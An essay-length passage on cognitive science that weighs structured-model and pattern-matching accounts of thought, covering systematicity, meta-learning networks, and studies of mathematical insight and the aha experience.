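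A language can also have a structure that its speakers do not use. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences such as "John is bald". One speaker might have memorised a hundred separate meanings, while another knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them. Both understand every sentence. If they learn an eleventh name from a single sentence, the speaker with the rule will understand ten new sentences and the memoriser only one. If an injury wiped out one name, the speaker with the rule would lose all ten sentences containing it, whereas the memoriser could lose any one sentence and keep the rest.

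### The argument from systematicity

Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, did not accept that human language is unbounded in any important sense. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that people get lost in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), replied that this shows a limit on performance, such as limited memory, rather than on competence. People easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn then gave an argument that works even if human abilities are finite.

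A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought has the same systematicity:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for other thoughts.
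2. To think something is to have a mental representation of it, as connectionists agree.
3. If the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, a mind that can form one should be able to form the other.
4. If the representations have no parts in common, it is a mystery why the two abilities always go together.
5. So mental representations have parts and a grammar. There is a language of thought.
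6. Connectionist representations lack this structure, so at the level of thought the mind is not a connectionist network.

The argument from systematicity to a language of thought is an inference to the best explanation, so a rival explanation of systematicity would weaken it. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the premise about systematicity held for animals too. They were prepared to bet that any animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

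To see their worry, suppose the room network has units for John, the girl and loving. The thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John would turn on the same three units. We could mark the difference by adding units for "John as lover" and "the girl as loved". But the opposite thought would need another pair, "the girl as lover" and "John as loved", and a network could have the first pair without the second. Training might supply both pairs, but nothing in the design explains why a person who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other.

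### A dilemma for networks

*Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they have described how a brain might run a symbolic system, as transistors run a cash register's procedure, and have not offered an alternative to such a system.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks, so the two sides could not really be disagreeing about structure. Paul Smolensky's method, from the same year, shows how a network might avoid the dilemma. In a simplified version, the pair of numbers (1, 2) stands for John and (3, 1) for the girl. To represent that John loves the girl, the network stores two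 pairs:

- the lover plus the loved: (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3)
- the lover minus the loved: (1, 2) − (3, 1) = (−2, 1)

For "the girl loves John", the sum is still (4, 3) but the difference is (2, −1). Adding the stored sum and difference and halving the result gives the lover's code, which in the original case is (1, 2), the code for John. Anyone with a code can go into either role, so the scheme is systematic, yet none of the stored numbers stands for John alone.

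Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that only the stored numbers exist in the network, so John's code cannot cause anything until the network extracts it. This seems too strict on Woodward's test, because changing John's code while leaving the girl's alone would change the stored numbers and whatever the network did with them. Whether such a network counts as implementing symbols is partly a matter of definition. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not settle whether brains work this way.

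### The return of the language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defended the language of thought without relying on systematicity. They listed six properties that tend to mark a language-like representation:

- It has separate parts, so that "square" can drop out of "pink square object" and leave the rest intact.
- Roles are independent of what fills them. "John" is the same symbol whether he loves or is loved.
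- It applies predicates to subjects, as in "Mary is tall".
- It contains logical operators such as "not", "or" and "if".
- The mind can use it in inferences automatically, without putting anything into words.
- It can stand for abstract categories, such as *bottle*, without specifying a shape or colour.

They argued that these properties occur together even in vision and in the minds of infants, where we would not expect anything like language. When people watch several moving objects, they keep a mental record of each. They may forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, or attribute one object's colour to another, which suggests that the record has separate parts. If an object briefly displays a picture of an apple, viewers are quicker to recognise the word "apple" when it later appears on the same object. Merely associated words, such as "bread" and "butter", do not produce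 this benefit.

The most direct evidence on pattern matching comes from a study by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues of how people learn made-up concepts. A "wudsy", for example, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers tested how well several computer models matched people's guesses. Models that classified new objects by their similarity to earlier examples did badly. The best models built hypotheses from "and", "or", "not" and "if", along with words like "every", and adjusted the probability of each hypothesis as examples came in.

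Commentators on the article disputed how much such results show. Adina Roskies and Colin Allen objected that the six properties are defined so loosely that even a set of maps, one showing where each colour is and another where each shape is, seems to have several of them. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argued that human thinking does not fit well with the predictions about separate parts, independent roles and logical operators. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepted that the mind has structured representations but denied that thinking consists of computation on symbols, and said that the article defends only the first claim.

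Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that the mind also uses images and associations, that many of the six properties may be unnecessary, and that future networks may match their data. These concessions make their view more plausible but harder to test. Like the defenders of pattern matching, they need to say in advance which results would count against their view.

### Causal models and learning from one example

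A mind could have a grammar of thought and still know nothing about how the world works. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines will also need causal models and intuitive theories of physics and psychology to learn as people do. For example, someone may notice that storms follow when a barometer's needle falls. If she also knows that low air pressure causes both, she can tell without trying it that pushing the needle down will not bring a storm.

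Their paper compares people with a network that learned to play *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. People scored much higher after two hours of play than the network did after about 924. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or barely beating a friend, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

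A structured model can learn a concept, such as a handwritten character, from one example. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum described a program that treats a character as the result of a series of pen strokes, each with a shape and a starting place relative to the others. Given one character from an unfamiliar alphabet, the program works out which strokes probably produced it. It can then recognise the character in someone else's handwriting, or draw a new version by varying the strokes slightly. In a test of picking the matching character out of 20, the program made errors 3.3% of the time, people 4.5%, and the best rival network 8%. Judges trying to tell its drawings from people's were right only about 52% of the time.

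The program had already learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to form strokes. Its learning from one example depended on a lot of earlier learning, and a defender of pattern matching can say the same about people. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes this alternative, in which people adapt visual features they have already learned instead of working out how something was made. The researchers who tested this idea found that people learned new objects from a few examples faster than the strongest image-recognition networks did. So those networks lacked something, though not necessarily a causal model.

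### A network trained on many small grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn with an experiment. They taught 25 people an artificial language whose sentences stood for rows of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, and "fep" meant three of whatever came before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. Other words swapped their neighbours or surrounded one with the other. After 14 examples, people had to translate 10 new sentences, some with a word they had only seen alone.

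The researchers gave the same task to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained it on a long series of similar tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, so that learning the words of one task did not help with the next. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, and it had to work out the new language from the examples in its input.

| | People | Network |
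|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers according to their probabilities. The best of ten trained networks got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer.

This was strong evidence against the claim that an ordinary network cannot generalise systematically, since Lake and Baroni had not built any symbols into it. The network's resemblance to people is weaker evidence about human thought, because the researchers had replaced some correct answers in its training with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. A symbolic program that knew the right grammar and had the same biases also predicted people's answers equally well. In a second task, where 29 other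 people guessed the meanings of instructions without any examples, the network did better than the symbolic program, but only after training on answers from other participants.

On two standard tests, the network handled new words in familiar kinds of sentence with error rates below 1%, but it failed every time on more complex kinds of sentence and on outputs longer than those in training. The researchers also did not claim that people acquire their skills by practising on thousands of small grammars.

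*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, published in 2025, extended the result. Its networks also learned from a series of tasks, and then handled combinations of colours and animals missing from their examples. Like people, they did better when related examples were grouped in blocks than when the examples were mixed.

Large general-purpose models have since done well on similar problems. Each puzzle in François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (2019) shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test. Neither result shows whether the systems match patterns or have learned to implement symbols. Answering that requires looking inside them, and researchers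 have found symbol-like mechanisms in some language models.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

In the experiments on made-up languages and concepts, the researchers supplied the examples. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, however, argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that human thinking is distinctive because people can produce evidence that does not yet exist. People form beliefs that the available data do not support, work out what would have to be true for those beliefs to hold, and run experiments to find out. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry". They say a language model cannot reason this way because it reflects what people have already written. For example, a model trained on everything written by 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth moves, because most of those texts put the Earth at the centre.

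Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that a machine carrying a person could never fly, because no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds and the heaviest ones struggle to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought such a machine was impossible. Otto Lilienthal died in a glider in 1896, and Samuel Langley's attempt failed in front of a crowd nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

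The brothers divided the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed. They built a wind tunnel, tested wings of many shapes and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. Their theory therefore led them to produce new data, which they needed to design their aircraft.

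This account shows how a theory can direct a search, but not that theories come from anything other than past patterns. Felin and Holweg themselves report that the Wrights studied birds, Lilienthal's records and the designs of earlier pioneers. They could reply that the records gave the brothers no reason to attend to the angle of a bird's wings and ignore its weight. But a pattern matcher that had learned from other machines might also treat steering as a problem separate from power.

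Langley and Lilienthal also believed in flight, so bold belief does not explain the Wright brothers' success either. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a favourable example, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which unsupported beliefs are delusions. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, for instance, published extensively on astrology. A study of the value of such beliefs would also have to count the ones that failed.

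Building the wind tunnel also did not require the Wrights to believe more than the evidence supported. LeConte's figures were for animals powered by muscle, so they provided little evidence about engines. And if success would be worth a hundred times what the experiments cost, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify trying.

The argument about 1633 assumes that a language model gives the most common answer in its training text. But a model's probabilities depend on the text it is continuing, so even a model trained on the text of 1633 could have continued a page of Galileo by agreeing with him. Later training that rewards correct solutions also changes which answers a model gives. Felin and Holweg cited Chollet's puzzles as evidence of AI systems' limits, while allowing that future systems might overcome those limits. The 2026 score removes that evidence, but the puzzles come with all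 the data needed to solve them, so they do not test the ability to decide what to find out.

### Where the predictions differ

Tests that could tell the two views apart change one thing and keep the rest constant:

| Change | If people use structured models | If people match patterns |
|---|---|---|
| They learn a new word from one sentence | They can use it in any sentence the grammar allows | They use it best in sentences like the one they heard |
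| The content is unfamiliar but the logic is the same | They do about as well | They do worse |
| A problem has more steps | They lose their place, and paper solves most of the difficulty | They still make errors at unfamiliar steps |
| Someone intervenes on a system they have only watched | They predict the effect from what causes what | They expect whatever usually went together |

People's answers depend on content, which favours pattern matching, unless content affects only how they read the problem or how much they can hold in mind. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, people handled new words well, which favours structured models, but a network trained on suitable tasks also handled them well.

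Chomsky's theory also predicts, as *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) explains, that the properties that enable people to learn human languages make other possible languages unlearnable for them. One example might be a language that forms negatives by inserting a word after every fourth word. A general pattern learner should have no special difficulty with such a rule. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on artificially distorted versions of it, and the models learned ordinary English more easily. This counts against the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, although it does not show that they share people's limits. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that Chomsky and other critics judge the models by the standards of contestable theories of language, but experimenters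 can test his prediction on people and machines without accepting his theory.

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* reports an experiment designed to separate the two views. People and neural networks uncovered hidden coloured squares on a board, trying to find all those of one colour. Some boards followed a simple abstract rule. Others were generated without such a rule but had closely matching statistics, so nearby squares predicted one another about as well. People did better on the boards with a rule, while the networks usually did better on those without one. The networks had learned only from boards like these, so the result is better evidence of what people bring to a new problem than of what today's language models can do.

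## What invention feels like and what the feeling shows

In the experiments described so far, researchers judged thinking by people's answers and mistakes. People also experience their own thinking, and many doubt that pattern matching could account for that experience. When people have a new idea, they don't notice themselves comparing the problem with earlier ones. The idea arrives, and they see why it works. Mathematicians have described this experience in unusual detail, and psychologists have tried to find out what it reveals about how invention works.

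### Reports from mathematicians

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known report of invention in a lecture to psychologists in Paris in 1908. He had spent a fortnight trying to prove that the functions now called Fuchsian functions could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs locked together. That night he constructed a first class of the functions. Later he left his home in Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto a bus in Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

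*The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (Hadamard, 1945) presents this report alongside others. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote that he had solved a problem after years of failure "like a sudden flash of lightning", and that he couldn't say what connected the solution with what he had known before. A noise once woke Hadamard, also a mathematician, and the solution to a problem immediately appeared to him, through an approach he had never tried.

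Psychologists had already published a questionnaire of about 30 questions for mathematicians, but Hadamard found hardly any significant mathematicians among those who answered. He also complained that it had no questions about how they had failed. When he made his own inquiry among mathematicians in America, he found that nearly all of them thought in vague images, without words or algebraic signs. Among the exceptions, George Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them in his head, George Pólya often found that a well-chosen word brought the decisive idea, and Jesse Douglas sometimes thought in the rhythm of words without the words themselves.

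For *Mathematical Discovery*, Liljedahl (2004) sent five of the original questions to 150 prominent mathematicians and received 25 replies. One respondent wrote that ideas come to him in the shower or while driving, and that many of them don't work very well. Several stressed luck, including happening to read a particular article or have a particular conversation. One said he rarely had moments of illumination except through such encounters, which showed him tools he hadn't known about or new uses for old ones.

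Alexander Grothendieck, who transformed algebraic geometry in the twentieth century, wrote that in his experience the proof always comes from the insight, never the other way round. He thought insight comes from a persistent feeling for the things one is studying and how they are related, and that the mathematician is guided by the coherence of an image that gradually emerges from the mist.

In many of these reports the idea comes suddenly, while the thinker is passive and often busy with something else. The thinker feels certain of the idea before checking it, and also seems to see why the result holds, as when Poincaré saw two sets of transformations as one. Not every idea comes suddenly, since Grothendieck's image emerges gradually. The reports also come from successful people remembering their successes, and a mathematician is more likely to describe a bus ride that led to a theorem than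 one that led to a mistake.

### The argument from the feeling

These reports suggest an argument against the theory that thinking is pattern matching:

1. To match patterns is to respond to a case by its likeness to earlier cases.
2. When mathematicians describe how their best ideas came to them, they usually describe seeing why something is so, and no comparison with earlier cases.
3. If a comparison had produced the idea, they would have noticed it.
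4. So a comparison did not produce the idea, and invention is not pattern matching.

The third step is the weak one. Hadamard himself observed that we recognise a friend by hundreds of facial features, though most people could name hardly any of them and just find the face familiar. If recognition is pattern matching, then people usually don't feel themselves matching anything, and the theory predicts that inventors won't notice a comparison. The fact that they don't notice one is therefore no evidence against the theory, but it doesn't support the theory either, because people might be equally unaware of manipulating a structured model.

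The differences among Hadamard's mathematicians also count against the third step. Birkhoff saw symbols and most of the others saw vague images. If experience showed the mechanism of thought, these people would have had different mechanisms for the same kind of work. That is possible, but they might equally have shared a mechanism and differed in the experiences that accompanied it.

The argument does have some force when it appeals to seeing why something is true. Someone who sees why a theorem holds can usually say which assumption it depends on and what would happen without it. A store of likenesses may not be enough to explain that ability. But other people can test the ability by asking her questions, whether or not her understanding also has a feeling of its own, as Strawson holds it does. Her answers would then be the evidence, and a machine could also give such answers or fail to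 give them.

### Poincaré's unconscious sieve

Poincaré proposed a mechanism for invention, in which conscious effort sets off unconscious work. He compared ideas to hooked atoms that hang motionless on a wall while the mind rests. Days of effort send some of them flying, and they keep colliding after the thinker has turned to something else. Some collisions join ideas that had never been together. Most of the combinations are useless and never reach consciousness. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), Poincaré compared the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination.

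On this account, the idea seems sudden because only the finished combination becomes conscious, and the thinker seems passive because the work went unobserved. The account also explains why inspiration tends to follow days of apparently wasted effort. For Poincaré, that effort selects which ideas will be in motion, which greatly reduces the number of possible combinations. A hundred ideas can form 161,700 different groups of three and more than 3.9 million groups of four. If preparation narrows the hundred to twenty, there are only 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four.

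Even then, something has to pick out the few good combinations. Poincaré thought that a sense of mathematical beauty acts as a sieve and lets through the combinations whose harmony moves the mathematician. But he found it hard to see how a sieve could apply the rules for choosing mechanically, since they are so delicate that people feel them and can hardly state them. Without an explanation of how it applies them, "the sieve" only names the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones, which is the kind of explanation Hommel complains about. Trained networks now show that a mechanism can apply standards nobody has written down, because it can learn them from examples. But Poincaré's account leaves open whether mathematicians judge a new proof's beauty by its resemblance to earlier elegant proofs or by testing its structure.

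### Simon's recognition and forgetting

Herbert Simon, whose chess experiments with Chase supported the pattern theory, thought he could explain sudden solutions without unconscious combining. In a 1966 essay he suggested that forgetting plays a large part in them. Suppose a man wants to hang a picture on a concrete wall. He decides to drill a hole, finds that his drill is too weak, and searches the garage for a better one. He notices a packet of adhesive hooks there but doesn't think about them because he is looking for a drill. He gives up and has lunch. By the afternoon he has forgotten the details of the search, but he still remembers that he wants to hang the picture and that there are hooks in the garage. He now thinks of using the hooks, and the idea seems to come from nowhere.

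According to Simon, people work through a hierarchy of goals, and the current subgoal determines how they use what they notice. During a break, the subgoals fade from short-term memory, while the main goal and the newly noticed facts remain in long-term memory. When people return to the problem, they choose new subgoals based on those facts.

The other part of Simon's account is recognition, and he held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives a person access to something in memory, and she becomes aware of what she has retrieved but not of how she retrieved it. An experienced mathematician has many patterns she can retrieve this way. Recognition is quick and effortless, and, like inspiration, it often brings confidence. Simon's account falls partly on each side of the dispute about pattern matching, because recognition responds to likeness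 while the hierarchy of goals is a structured model.

Hadamard had considered an earlier version of the forgetting theory and accepted it for some cases. A mathematician who solves a problem after leaving it for several months may well have forgotten a misleading idea. But Hadamard thought that forgetting could not explain Poincaré's idea on the bus. Forgetting helps a new attempt succeed, and Poincaré was chatting, not attempting the problem, when the idea came to him in less than a second. The idea also wasn't trivial, since he had to work through its verification in Caen.

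Recognition answers part of this objection, because it takes less than a second and can be much quicker than proof. A witness may recognise a man at once and then need hours to establish who he is. But recognition also needs a cue, and nobody knows what in Coutances could have supplied one. We can't choose between Poincaré's theory and Simon's from the story alone, and laboratory evidence about breaks doesn't make the choice easy either. In 2009 Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies and found that setting a problem aside helps on average, which both theories predict.

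### Hints that solvers did not credit

An experimenter can supply the cue and then ask people where their idea came from. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two strings from the ceiling of a room and asked people to tie them together. The strings were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers, extension cords and other objects, so there were several solutions. Maier wanted the least obvious one, which was to tie a weight such as the pliers to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

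Of 61 people, 24 found this solution without help. When the others got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a string, as if by accident, so that it swung slightly. If that didn't help, he gave a more direct hint. After the hints another 23 people succeeded, typically within 45 seconds of seeing the string move, and 14 never did. When Maier asked the successful ones how they had thought of the pendulum, most did not mention the moving string. One said it had just dawned on him. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even when Maier pressed them, fewer than a third said the hint had helped.

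Like Poincaré, the solvers reported that the idea came to them, either from nowhere or from a picture in the mind. The experimenter could see a likely cause in the room, the brushing of the string, and solutions followed this hint so quickly that it is hard to believe it had no effect. But even though the solvers didn't know where the idea came from, they could still explain their actions correctly. If one of them tied the pliers to the string because the string would then swing within reach, that was her reason, and she knew it. By Malle's test, the brushing of the string was a cause of her having the idea, not a reason she acted on.

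Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used Maier's experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) to argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They claimed that when people explain themselves, they mostly apply common theories about what causes such behaviour, much as an onlooker would. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Of these shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit, weave or sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone asked about it denied that it had made any difference.

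Critics made several objections. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that in many such experiments each participant sees only one version of a situation, so no participant can observe an effect that shows up only when researchers compare groups. The shoppers' explanations for choosing their stockings may also have been partly true. If a shopper examined the pairs from left to right and each seemed at least as good as the one before, position may have made the final pair's knit seem finest to her, and she may have chosen it for that reason.

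In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Simon argued that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People who think aloud as they work can report whatever they are attending to. People asked afterwards why they did something may have forgotten the cause or never attended to it, so they guess. Later work suggests that careful questioning also helps. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs, then secretly swapped the chosen one. In earlier studies most people had failed to notice such swaps and had given reasons for a choice they never made. Petitmengin's participants noticed 80% of the time when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen.

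So Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is too sweeping, but it holds for where an inventor's ideas come from. She can often report the steps she took and the pictures that passed through her mind, but her account of what made an idea appear is unreliable, especially when she attended only to the idea itself. Researchers have found a similar mismatch between how a language model adds numbers and the explanation it generates of how it added them.

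### Feeling close to a solution

Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) had people work on algebra problems and on puzzles that psychologists use to produce insight. In one such puzzle, water lilies on a lake double in area every 24 hours and cover it after 60 days, and the solver must say when they cover half of it. Many people start calculating or say 30 days, until they see that the lake must be half covered one doubling earlier, on day 59. Every 15 seconds while they worked, participants rated how "warm" they felt, meaning how close to the answer. Their ratings rose gradually on the algebra problems but stayed low on the insight puzzles until just before the solution.

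This confirms that people feel the suddenness at the time and don't just add it when they tell the story later. However, it shows only that they did not feel themselves getting closer. In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people pairs of three-word sets. Only one set in each pair had a fourth word that went with all three. People who couldn't find the fourth word still picked the right set more often than chance, so they had made some progress without knowing the answer.

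A solution may also feel more sudden when little work remains after the key idea, however long the search for that idea took. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, asked people to work out how a magician had done his tricks. Once solvers had the key idea, 24 of the tricks needed nothing further and 11 needed more steps. On a scale from 0 to 100, correct solutions had an average suddenness rating of 56 for the tricks that needed nothing further and 47 for those that needed more steps, although both kinds took about equally long to solve.

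A study of picture puzzles suggests a similar explanation for the "aha" itself. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024) gave 160 Russian speakers puzzles such as "EYES²", which stands for "squared eyes", a Russian expression for astonishment. People rated each puzzle's difficulty within five seconds of seeing it and again once they knew the answer. The more the rating fell, the stronger the aha tended to be. People who failed to solve a puzzle rated their aha after seeing the answer, so the feeling does not require having invented anything. Moroshkina and colleagues suggest that it arises when a problem that looked hard turns out to be unexpectedly easy to understand.

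### Wrong answers that feel right

Danek and Wiley tested whether the feeling of insight accompanies only correct solutions, as it should if it came only from understanding a problem. They showed 70 students short films of 37 magic tricks, each up to three times. As soon as a student thought she knew the method, she pressed a key, rated her feeling of aha from 0 to 100, and typed her solution. Nobody told her whether she was right. The researchers left out two tricks that no one solved.

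| | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 654 | 1,124 |
| Average aha | 66.5 | 52.3 |
| Average certainty | 70.6 | 56.1 |
| Average pleasure | 66.1 | 56.7 |
| Average suddenness | 55.7 | 47.2 |

Correct solutions brought stronger ahas on average, even without feedback. But 417 of the wrong solutions, or 37%, had an aha rating above the average for correct ones. There were only 654 correct solutions, so at least 39% of the solutions with ratings that high were wrong. If about half of the correct solutions were above their own average, about 56% of the solutions with such strong ahas were wrong, compared with 63% of all solutions. In this experiment, solutions with a strong aha were more likely to be right, but many were still wrong.

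These figures probably understate how useful the feeling can be in easier tasks. The tricks were hard, the researchers encouraged students to offer ideas they weren't sure of, and an answer that missed a key element counted as wrong. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues found that, in each of four kinds of puzzle, people were right more often when they reported solving a problem by insight than when they reported working it out.

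The size of this advantage depends on the task. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, gave students classic insight puzzles, puzzles that call for step-by-step reasoning, and word puzzles in which one word had to go with three others, as "sweet" goes with "potato", "tooth" and "heart". Students who solved more of the classic insight puzzles also tended to report stronger ahas on them, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.41 for the word puzzles and 0.02, or almost none, for the step-by-step puzzles. But problems that yield to step-by-step reasoning can produce the feeling too. The average aha on those puzzles was 35 out of 100, compared with 45 on the classic ones.

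The certainty can even carry over to a claim that the insight gives no evidence for. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed people factual claims with one word scrambled. When people unscrambled the word with a feeling of insight, they were more inclined to judge the whole claim true, even if it was false.

### What mathematicians do before an insight

In all these studies people rated their own experience. Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, instead looked for signs in mathematicians' behavior that an insight was coming. They filmed mathematicians with doctoral-level training working alone at blackboards in their own departments. The mathematicians worked on problems from the Putnam competition, a six-hour contest for American undergraduates in which the median score is usually zero or one out of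 120.

One researcher, who did not know what the study was testing, noted every time a mathematician's attention moved to a different piece of writing or drawing on the board, judging by gaze, gestures and speech. Another noted every spoken insight, such as "Oh, I see!" They recorded 4,653 shifts of attention and 27 spoken insights in 14 proof sessions. The main analysis excludes a mathematician who took part in a pilot and covers the other six, who each worked on one problem about sets and one about geometry. Their 12 sessions lasted about four hours in all and included 24 insights.

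To measure how predictable each shift was, Tabatabaeian and colleagues used surprisal:

*h* = −log₂ *P*

Here *P* is the probability of the shift, estimated from what the mathematician had done in the previous 60 seconds. A shift that was certain has a surprisal of 0, one with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1, and one with a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3. One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers, and she usually looked from it to a nearby list of numbers. Those shifts had an average surprisal of about 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44. About 30 seconds before one of her insights, she looked instead from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board. That shift had a probability of 0.11 and a surprisal of about 3.2.

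The researchers expected such changes because of a simple model. It represents a person's understanding as a number *U* between 0 (complete misconception) and 1 (complete understanding), which changes over time as follows:

d*U*/d*t* = γ*I* − *F*

The term on the left is the rate at which understanding changes. *I* is innovation, which raises understanding, and *F* is fixation on the first idea, which lowers it. The number γ sets the strength of innovation. In the simulations, *F* = *U*(1 − *U*) and *I* = (1 − *U*)² / (0.1² + (1 − *U*)²).

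When *U* is 0.5, *F* is 0.25 and *I* is about 0.96. If γ is 0.20, then γ*I* is about 0.19, which is less than 0.25, so understanding falls and settles at about 0.27. If γ is 0.27, then γ*I* is about 0.26 and understanding rises. At a γ of about 0.26, the low resting point disappears and understanding climbs rapidly towards 1. A small, gradual increase in γ can therefore cause a sudden insight.

The model also includes small random disturbances. As γ approaches 0.26, the pull back towards the low resting point weakens, so the same disturbances move *U* further and for longer. The probabilities of moving between items on the board depend on *U*, so the simulated mathematician's behaviour becomes harder to predict when *U* varies more, even while average understanding is still low.

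The real mathematicians showed a similar pattern:

| Average surprisal | Just before an insight | Just after | At other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Mathematicians | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.07 |

Their behaviour began to grow less predictable more than two minutes before they announced an insight, was least predictable shortly afterwards, and then became more predictable again. To check whether the timing was a coincidence, the researchers shuffled the order of the shifts within each session 500 times. The rise in unpredictability before an insight was larger than chance would readily produce (*P* = 0.03), and the evidence for the rise afterwards was stronger (*P* < 0.01).

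The effect is small, however. A surprisal of 1.07 corresponds to a probability of 0.48, and 1.23 to 0.43. Nobody could tell from one unusual glance that an insight was coming. Forecasting insights would require counting how often behaviour becomes less predictable without an insight following. The study also included only six mathematicians and counted only the insights they spoke aloud, whether or not these led to a proof.

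The cause of the change is also uncertain. Tabatabaeian and colleagues say that their model is not a realistic account of the psychology. Frustration might make a mathematician less attached to an idea, or she might decide to try something new. She might also happen to glance from one drawing on the blackboard to another, such as from a line to a triangle, and see how they are related. In that case she has received a cue, like the people who saw Maier's string move. None of these possibilities is specific to pattern matching or to structured models. But the study gives direct evidence that an insight can feel sudden to a mathematician even when her behaviour has been changing for minutes.

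### The phenomenological fallacy

In 1956 the philosopher Ullin Place gave the name "phenomenological fallacy" to the mistake of treating a report of how things seem as a description of a picture on a screen inside the head. Someone who stares at a bright light may afterwards report a green patch in front of her. She is saying how things seem to her, and the process in her brain need not be green.

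Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, think that research on insight has made the same mistake. A solution can seem to come from nowhere even if a step-by-step process produced it. They also object that many experimenters reason in a circle, classifying a problem as solved by insight if the solver reports an aha, then explaining the aha by saying that an insight process produced it. This procedure could not detect an aha that came from some other process.

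Their alternative is to study how people solve the problems, regardless of what the solvers feel. One example is PRODIGI, a model of the nine-dot problem, in which people try to cross out nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Only about 5% of people manage it within ten minutes, because some of the lines have to extend beyond the square. At each step PRODIGI divides the number of remaining dots by the number of remaining lines, and looks for a line that crosses out at least that many. The first line should therefore cross out at least 2.25 dots, which means three. Many lines inside the square meet this criterion, so the model keeps trying them.

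When no promising lines are left, PRODIGI compares its failed attempts, detects that they differed in length, angle and direction, and starts to vary these properties. It may then draw a longer line that goes outside the square, without representing the principle that lines may do so. Ormerod and Ross report that its performance is close to people's. They add that people who already know they must go outside the square often need several attempts and sometimes still fail, so the supposed insight is not enough to solve the problem.

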